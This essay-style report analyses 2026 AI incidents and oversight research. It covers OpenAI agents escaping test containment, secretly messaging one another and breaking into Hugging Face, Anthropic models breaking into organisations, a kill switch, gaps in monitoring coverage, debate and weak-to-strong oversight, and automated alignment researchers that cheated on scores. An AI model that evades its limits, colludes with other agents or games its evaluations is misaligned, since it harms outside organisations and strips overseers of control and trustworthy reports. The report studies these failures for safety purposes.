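Civil aviation has long practiced all six. An airliner carries recorders built to survive a crash, so investigators can reconstruct its last minutes even if everyone on board died. Authorities can ground every aircraft of the same type. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board works out the cause, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, decides what airlines and manufacturers must change. The manufacturer supplies engineers and data but does not write the conclusions. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. The rules make prevention the investigation's only purpose and keep questions of blame separate.

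In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air off the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers altered them to guard against the causes they thought most likely, especially fire. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody had established the cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples. Engineers then put a whole cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure, as if the aircraft were climbing and descending, until the metal failed. The cause was metal fatigue, which the earlier alterations did nothing to prevent. The inquiry published its findings, which rival manufacturers could use in their own jets.

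### Why errors have to stay small

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try a new technology until they can show it will do no harm. He argued that nobody can show this in advance, because people discover many dangers and remedies only by trying things. A society that forbids risky trials also loses the safety they would have brought, for example from a new drug. He preferred to accept many small dangers in order to learn how to avoid large ones.

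His argument depends on the errors staying small. If one copy of an agent deletes a customer's files, the company can restore them and look for the fault. If 10,000 copies with the same fault delete every customer's files in one afternoon, the company learns the same lesson but may not survive. Someone also has to act on the small errors. In 2026, OpenAI's agents made several small errors before a large one, and OpenAI did not act on them in time.

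### The failures of 2026

| Failure | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Response | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model acts outside its restrictions | Before July | During limited internal use | Paused access, later restored it | 20 July |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before disclosing it | Chose not to disclose it | 5 September |
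| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Paused some tests and training | 30 July |
| OpenAI models access data in the Australian Medicare case | 18 June | August | Notified the government | 10 September, to the government |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alarm on 19 July, traced on 20 July | Stopped the evaluations, then paused training | 21 July |
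| An OpenAI model in training gains internet access | 20 September | Apparently the same day | Halted training until 1 October | By 25 September |

Some accounts give different dates. Fortune (2026) says the July attack began on the 9th, when the agents got into another company's platform before reaching Hugging Face. A Reuters report by Singh, as one news site printed it, puts the September incident on the 2nd, but OpenAI gives the 20th, which fits an 11-day halt ending on 1 October.

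OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the Medicare access, and told the Australian government 84 days after it happened. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins three to four months after the earliest, which Anadolu Agency dates to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta came forward in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to search their own records.

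### Warnings that nobody put together

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first warning to 12 May, two months before the breach. That day, an agent meant to work alone during training left a message for other agents. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both problems in late May. In late June agents gained administrator rights over an internal service, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage of that service.

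The security team opened an investigation the next day. It closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. But the response's leaders did not understand that agents had been communicating, although another team had seen it weeks earlier. They treated the incident as a faulty service and missed the larger problem, which was that a group of agents was working together to get around their limits.

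Evaluations resumed on 7 July, according to CyberScoop. By the 8th, agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face. As with the Comet, people had resumed work after a repair that did not address the cause.

Hugging Face noticed the attack by AI agents before OpenAI did. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted it to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July, activity inside OpenAI's own network set off an alarm there. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some logins it had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same agents. By then, Axios reports, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded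 four private code repositories.

Stopping an AI system quickly cannot retrieve information that has already spread. When OpenAI's long-running model published a result against its user's instructions, OpenAI quickly withdrew the result. But other entrants in the same public contest had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This did little harm, but a leaked password would spread the same way.

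### Finding the cause and changing the system

OpenAI looked for the causes of the July breach in the agents' training and in the test they were taking. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up, and some began to look for answers outside the test. Many found the right answer but carried on for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

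Training had probably made this worse. In one run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and OpenAI found that training then reinforced the behaviour. This explanation is more useful than a list of the weaknesses the agents exploited, because it predicts what they will do once those weaknesses are fixed.

OpenAI is now training models to recognise a broken task and ask for help or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. It is also setting clearer rules for staff on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. These rules address the failure between late May and 5 July, when a warning did not reach the people who needed it. After the earlier trial, OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and it trained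 the long-running model to remember them better.

OpenAI made many of these changes during pauses. Immediately after the July breach, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After the September incident, it halted training again and restarted on 1 October with its frontier models offline. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

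The blogger Zvi warns that developers who keep patching the latest fault are "sitting on a time bomb". The worry is that each patch removes the visible fault but leaves the underlying tendency. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra gives this some support. OpenAI held the model back in September because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, even though the company had been training against that tendency since the summer. The model might have been worse without this training, but the problem persisted after the first attempts to fix it.

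### Checking the repairs

OpenAI reran the test to see what its safeguards would have done in July. Models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT for customers. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results suggest that leaving the ordinary safeguards off was a serious mistake. They are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would work in the next incident, because OpenAI had refined its monitoring using what it learned from this one.

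The September incident was a harder test because nobody had designed it. Containment failed again, two months after the July repairs. But a monitor caught the failure, according to The Insider, and the model had only contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI did much better at noticing and stopping the problem than in July.

In its July repairs, OpenAI kept a few connections that its training systems needed. When OpenAI's own agents attacked its defences, they found weaknesses in almost every one of those connections that the repairs had not fixed, Business Standard reports.

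Outside checks have been slower. In their October review, METR and Redwood Research estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of internal traffic from agents using OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The other 6 to 25 per cent was not monitored. The review predates most of OpenAI's later repairs, so it cannot show whether they worked.

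### Control Room

Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November, is meant to make stopping a model quick and reliable. A researcher or a monitoring system can withdraw a job's permission to use a model, and the software running the model then refuses all further requests (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

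CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the research program may keep running after a stop order, although it gets no more output from the model. A command the model has already issued might therefore still finish.

The 35 seconds also start only when the order to stop arrives. In July, agents took less than 13 hours to gain control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the breach began. OpenAI's August rules still allowed about an hour for the alert and the decision to stop, so eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the whole response by only about 1 per cent.

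Control Room saves far more time if a monitor can order a job stopped without waiting for staff, but the monitor's false alarms would then stop legitimate work. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system. According to CIOL, the company also has not said how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistakes.

### Telling others

Developers can learn from one another's failures because they often have the same weaknesses. ITPro reports that misconfigurations from a single outside testing firm led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. An early warning from one of the three might have protected the others.

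OpenAI did not give such a warning about the wiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stayed quiet for weeks about a case that closely resembled the events leading to the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the long-dormant site. OpenAI acknowledged the case the day after the researchers published their findings.

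CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* gives OpenAI's explanation that the case did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. But a case like this can help other developers look for the same behaviour before it does serious harm.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports. Any employee can now flag a case for review. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. That would be a large improvement, since OpenAI discovered some of the first six cases on 25 May, 114 days before publishing them, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. But complex cases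 have no deadline, and the most serious failures are likely to be complex. Aviation investigators aim to publish a preliminary report within 30 days, even when the cause is still unknown.

OpenAI has also been searching its records for earlier incidents. Singh reports that by 23 October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These organisations can now check their systems, but the public cannot judge from the total how serious the cases were.

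Independent investigations of AI failures remain narrower than those in aviation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the six days after 13 July, when agents were active in OpenAI's own network. A developer that sets the dates of an outside inquiry can exclude warnings it missed, even unintentionally.

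### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and misleading the public about safety, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped their testing environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state argues that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large.

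Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants court orders, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be $200,000 for each defendant, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more. No court has ruled on the claims.

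OpenAI replies that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It says it takes misalignment seriously, and points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new reporting framework. The disclosures from Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's claim that other labs face the same problem. They do not rebut the charge that OpenAI missed warnings, and OpenAI itself accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

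The case could also make developers less willing to record and report their failures. American law keeps the safety board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, and a confidential scheme lets pilots report their own mistakes. AI developers have no comparable protection, but they are also not subject to an independent board that can investigate whatever it considers relevant.

### Whether this amounts to learning

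OpenAI's faster detection in September is the best evidence that it is learning, but the improvement may look larger than it is, partly because people have had less time to find failures from the autumn than from the summer. A list of failures drawn up in November can include one from September only if somebody noticed it within about two months. If OpenAI's agents had done something like the Medicare access on 20 October, and the company took as long to report it as it did the Medicare access, the affected government would not hear about it until 12 January.

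The repeated failures of containment count against OpenAI. The relapse on 8 July counts against it more than the September incident, because by July people inside the company had already seen the behaviour that its repair failed to address. The September incident was closer to the kind of error Wildavsky wanted people to learn from, because it was small and OpenAI went on to look for other weaknesses before its agents could seriously exploit them. It is harder to say whether the incident stayed small more because of better safeguards or luck, since a model with internet access could have contacted something more sensitive than a chatbot.

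A short period without serious incidents will not show whether anything has improved at OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach and the September incident were about ten weeks apart. If serious incidents occurred at random at that average rate, OpenAI would have a 42 per cent chance of going two months without one even if nothing had improved. By the rule of three, it would need about 30 weeks without an incident to rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. Counting from the restart on 1 October, those 30 weeks would end in late April 2027, and OpenAI may be training different models by then.

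## Using AI systems to help with oversight

If developers replace their models before anyone has finished learning how the old ones fail, people will need to learn faster, and AI models are an obvious source of help. A model can supervise the training of a stronger model, research how to align its successors, or help a person judge another system's work.

### Helping a person to judge

In the simplest arrangement, a person still makes the decision. For example, an engineer might have to decide whether a large change to a payment program is safe to run.

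1. An agent writes the change.
2. A second model reads it and reports specific faults, for example that one line charges a customer twice if the bank responds slowly.
3. The engineer checks each reported fault, in this case by running the program against a simulated slow bank.
4. The engineer accepts or rejects the change, and the developer can use that decision to train the agent.

If a code change contains 100 faults and the engineer reviewing it would find 40 alone, an assistant that points out half of the other 60 raises the number found to 70. This works because a specific fault is easier to confirm than to find. But if the assistant reports that no faults remain, the engineer can only confirm this by searching the whole program again.

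An assistant may also be persuasive and wrong. In a variant called debate, two models argue for opposite answers, in the hope that each exposes the other's false claims. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which the models argue for three rounds and a judge who has not seen the source text picks a winner from the transcript. The paper warns that advanced models might collude to deceive the judge, and that some answers may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

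### Building each overseer from the last

People have too little time to review everything a model does, even with an assistant. Paul Christiano suggested that they focus on the decisions they would learn most from. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) illustrates this with an amateur chess player who can understand a stronger player's move by studying the alternatives for several hours. But the amateur may still criticise a move and later realise it was correct.

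To oversee systems that surpass people at nearly everything, Christiano proposed that people use System 1 to evaluate a more capable System 2, then use System 2 to help train System 3, and so on. The human role would shrink at each step, and Christiano worried that later systems might drift from human values, much as a large organisation can pursue goals its members would not like.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification:

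1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, such as what the greatest risks in a 100-page design are, and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly.
5. The person and the improved model repeat the process with harder questions.

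At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer easy questions. If each question splits into four, then after ten successful rounds the model approximates the work of about a million people at the bottom of a hierarchy, each answering one small question.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The model learned to solve them from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments do not show whether people can split real tasks this way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that splitting removes the difficulty, because experts could disagree about the smaller questions too. One such question might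 be how much a particular experiment reveals about a new model's aims.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Any such chain depends on a stronger model learning from a weaker one without merely copying its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models in place of human supervisors.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included.
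2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student gets 75 per cent, and the copy trained on correct answers gets 90 per cent, then the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that gave exactly the same answers as its supervisor would recover none of it.

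| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence in the student's own answers raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training through two models of intermediate size helped substantially |
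| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Intermediate models did not help |

The student can beat its supervisor because it already knows a lot from its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. The results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers align models today. Students also began to learn their supervisors' mistakes if training went on too long. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Measuring how much of the gap was recovered also requires them, so nobody could do it for a task that only the stronger model can do.

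Burns and colleagues also point out that a future model may be much better at imitating people than their student models were at imitating small models, so it might copy human mistakes more readily. The student models had also learned from text written by people, which may have made human-level abilities unusually easy to bring out.

Later work has made the limits clearer. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) finds that, in an image recognition test, the student recovers steadily less of the gap as the supervisor gets weaker relative to it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and what the training rewards. It also confirms that the student should not train too long on weak labels.

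### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels and colleagues measure oversight with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. A player who is d points behind an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Engels and colleagues study four games in which one model tries to evade oversight and another tries to stop it. They give each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an evader, then compare these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. In both the games and the votes, the ratings imply a 50 per cent chance of winning for equally rated models and about 9 per cent for a model 400 points behind.

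| Game | What the evader tries to do | Who gains more from general ability | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its role from five villagers | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Lead the judge to a wrong answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | Evader | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

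The figure for debate is much higher than the other three partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four figures are estimates from lines fitted to the game results, and they assume the best number of steps in a chain of overseers. Success generally falls as the gap grows. The games are also simple, and the evaders were instructed to deceive, so the percentages are not forecasts for real oversight. The Backdoor Code result is also less clear than it looks, since more capable models did better mainly because more of their hidden functions worked, not because they hid them better.

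In a chain, each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer if the check succeeds. Adding steps makes each check easier, but every added step is another chance to fail.

Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating, both as an overseer and as the system being overseen. The result depends on which role has the advantage when the two models are equally capable.

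| Number of steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither has an advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain helps in the first case, although even the best one fails two times in three, and it makes things worse in the second. Developers who plan to rely on a chain therefore need to give the overseer an advantage other than greater capability, perhaps by letting it read the other model's full logs and internal activations. The calculation also treats the checks as independent, but Engels and colleagues caution that in practice an error at one step could affect the next.

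### Models that do alignment research

Models can also look for better ways to align other models. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces safety failures such as political bias with little human help. In April, Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that the copies recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23 per cent in seven. Anthropic has since said that Claude can cheat in such work by obtaining test answers it should not have or reporting only its best results.

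The most detailed study is Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure. These include deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure as follows:

1. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposes a training method.
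2. It writes a short paper explaining the method before it sees any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and shares the result with the other agents, who can build on it.

A method's score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes, and methods that significantly reduce the model's general ability do not count. The agents found methods that improved the score for all ten failures. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The leading methods also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

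Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours developing a method. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's general ability and scored above zero.

But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their ideas and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the top score favours methods that did well by chance. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' average of 85 per cent with the humans'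 average of 20 per cent, but puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20 per cent. The study therefore supports the claim that agents can search through many methods cheaply more strongly than the claim that they have better research judgement.

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a test in its training data or disguised a banned plan. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor, so the two could share blind spots. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal cheating in its reasoning, which may not be true of later models.

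Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. But the two models were just two points apart on a general capability index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also directly optimising the score used to judge its success, which covered only the ten failures. The result is encouraging for models close in capability, but it is weak evidence that the method would work across a large gap.

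An earlier version of the study was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. That is fairer, because an agent cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them. Others may appear only after days of work, which makes each experiment much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability.

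### The circularity problem

Suppose developers want to know whether their next model would betray them if given more power. They cannot answer this alone, so they ask their current model to investigate. To decide whether to trust its answer, they have to judge the investigation, which may be as hard as answering the original question. They can test the current model on questions with known answers, but they don't need its help with those.

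Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that this could lead to disaster even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish tasks with clear standards of success, such as proving a theorem, from tasks where people's judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment research includes many tasks of the second kind, because a developer cannot safely give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to run safer tests instead and judge how much the results reveal about what the model would do.

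Training on human approval makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes of a kind reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time and 100 of a kind they catch 10 per cent of the time. If training removes every mistake they catch, reviewers will find only 18 mistakes in similar work, down from 100, an apparent improvement of 82 per cent. But the true number has only halved, from 200 to 100, and 90 of those left are of the kind reviewers usually miss.

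AI systems that do research may also make mistakes that people do not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent whose choice of file name reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

Sound studies can together support a false conclusion if they all rely on the same mistaken theory. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its next model is scheming, and ten studies find no sign of it. Each study would always clear an honest model and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make every study clear a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then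 about 1 in 41, and another 90 studies based on the same theory would hardly change it.

Science usually corrects such errors eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues fear that a developer could release a dangerous model on the strength of a mistaken assessment before anyone found the mistake. Such a mistake matters most if the resulting failure would be irrecoverable.

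### Where the replies hold

One argument for using AI systems to help with oversight is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This holds for a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify, or a software fault that an engineer can reproduce. The argument is much weaker when an assistant claims that something is absent, for example that a system has no hidden aim or that a million lines of code contain no remaining faults. An assistant is therefore more trustworthy when it gives people a reason to stop that they can check than when it tells them it is safe to continue.

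Another approach is to have several independent models check the same work. As with layers of safeguards, this helps only if they make different mistakes. A developer can measure the overlap by planting errors in some work. If two models each miss 10 errors in 100, and eight of those are the same, the second model catches only two of the 10 errors the first missed. But this test only measures overlap on the kinds of errors people think to plant.

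Developers can also limit AI to work whose results they can verify. Chen and colleagues show that such work includes some useful alignment research, and delegating it gives people more time for the rest. But somebody still has to decide whether the tests measure what matters. For each failure, the agents worked on three to five tests at once. When they worked on only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

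Researchers can measure how much AI assistance helps people check work they could not check alone. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether it brings non-experts closer to the right answer on tasks that experts can judge. They also suggest using finished research that is too recent for the model to have learned about. Researchers could repeat these tests with stronger models and harder tasks to find where the assistance stops helping. The results would still come from cases where somebody knew the answer, so developers would have to extrapolate to models that no expert can judge.

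## Judging whether control keeps pace with capability

A developer can limit a model, monitor it and repair its faults, but models may still improve faster than people get better at controlling them. To judge whether this is happening, people would have to compare how fast capability grows with how fast three other things improve: how much misbehaviour their monitoring catches, how low a failure rate their evidence can support before a new model arrives, and how quickly they can repair a fault. They have several imperfect measures of capability but almost no comparable measures of the other three.

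### How fast capability is growing

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled human would take. At 50 per cent success, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Several later estimates are about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates 4.2 months using the horizon at 80 per cent success, and Anthropic gives roughly the same figure.

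METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview has already reached "at least 16 hours". METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

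Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch finds that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, and it has kept roughly that pace since.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares Epoch's index to IQ. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not necessarily as large a gain in ability as a rise from 85 to 100, because the size of a point depends on how the scale was built. The post also warns that a shared measurement fault may be why both the index and the time horizons show faster progress since 2024.

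Public scores leave out models that developers already use internally. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the acceleration is clear only if one counts such models. Staff learning to control a new model face this internal pace because they use the model before the public does.

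METR says the pace of progress since October 2025 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. The tests favour tasks that are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

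METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI helping with the research. If that is right, the doubling time may not stay at four months. METR sees no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

### Two ways to fall behind

No agreed series of measurements like this exists for control. The nearest counterpart to a time horizon would be the longest task whose result people can reliably check. Developers could also track the share of staged misbehaviour that their monitors catch, or the number of days between a failure and a tested fix. A few such figures exist, but each comes from one company at one moment, and some indicate improvement while others indicate decline. OpenAI noticed its September incident much sooner than its July one,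 but its models became harder to monitor.

Suppose capability doubles every four months, and oversight capacity, the amount of work people can check properly, doubles every year. In two years, capability would grow 64-fold and oversight capacity fourfold, so the ratio of capability to oversight capacity would grow sixteenfold. The four-month figure comes from the time horizons, but the one-year figure is a guess, and neither capability nor oversight capacity is really a single number.

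| Capability doubles every | Oversight capacity doubles every | Ratio after two years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 16 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 4 |
| 8 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 8 months | 6 months | 0.5 |

On these assumptions, halving the pace of capability helps more than doubling the pace of oversight. A ratio of 16 does not mean 16 times the risk, since people may have started with more oversight capacity than they needed, but it does mean that any spare capacity will run out.

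People can also run out of time to collect evidence. Suppose a model does 10,000 independent tasks a day and its developer replaces it after seven weeks. If it completes all 490,000 tasks without a failure, the rule of three supports a claim that it fails at most about once in 163,000 tasks. Supporting a claim of at most 1 in a million would take 3 million tasks without a failure, or 300 days. Seven weeks is the median time a model has spent at the top of Epoch's index. Customers often keep using a model after a better one appears, but a company that always wants the best model would switch about that often.

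Running more copies helps less than it seems to. At 100,000 tasks a day, the company would reach 3 million in 30 days, but a model that fails once in a million tasks would then fail every ten days instead of every hundred. If the company cares how many days pass between serious failures, running more tasks a day doesn't shorten the test. Showing that failures happen less than once in 100 days takes 300 days without one at any volume, and seven weeks without one can show only that they happen less than about once in 16 days.

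### How far trust carries over

The 300 days would be less of an obstacle if people could combine a new model's record with the old one's. A bank's spending cap limits every model equally, so evidence about the cap carries over in full. Staged examples of misbehaviour can still be used to test a monitor, but a new model may recognise them more often. Evidence about how the old model behaved is useful only if the new model behaves similarly.

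Conservative Bayesian inference can estimate how many tasks a new model must complete without failing before a company can trust it. Suppose a company is 95 per cent sure that its old model fails at most once in 163,000 tasks, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that the successor fails less than once in 10,000. If it relied only on the successor's record, it would need 30,000 tasks without a failure, by the rule of three. The table shows how many it would need if it also had some confidence, on separate grounds, that the successor is no worse than the old model.

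| Confidence that the successor is no worse | Clean tasks the successor needs |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1,960 |
| 90% | 12,500 |
| 75% | 21,700 |
| 50% | 32,400 |

The old record saves more than half of the testing at 90 per cent, but none at 50 per cent. OpenAI's recent history does not justify a high figure, because GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra in some respect. But two models are a small sample, and a company can reasonably expect more continuity after a light retraining than after a new design.

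Anthropic is now trying to identify in advance which changes would break that continuity. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. If the assessment works, staff will know which parts of the old evidence to discard even before they have a new model to test.

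### Perplexity as a common measure

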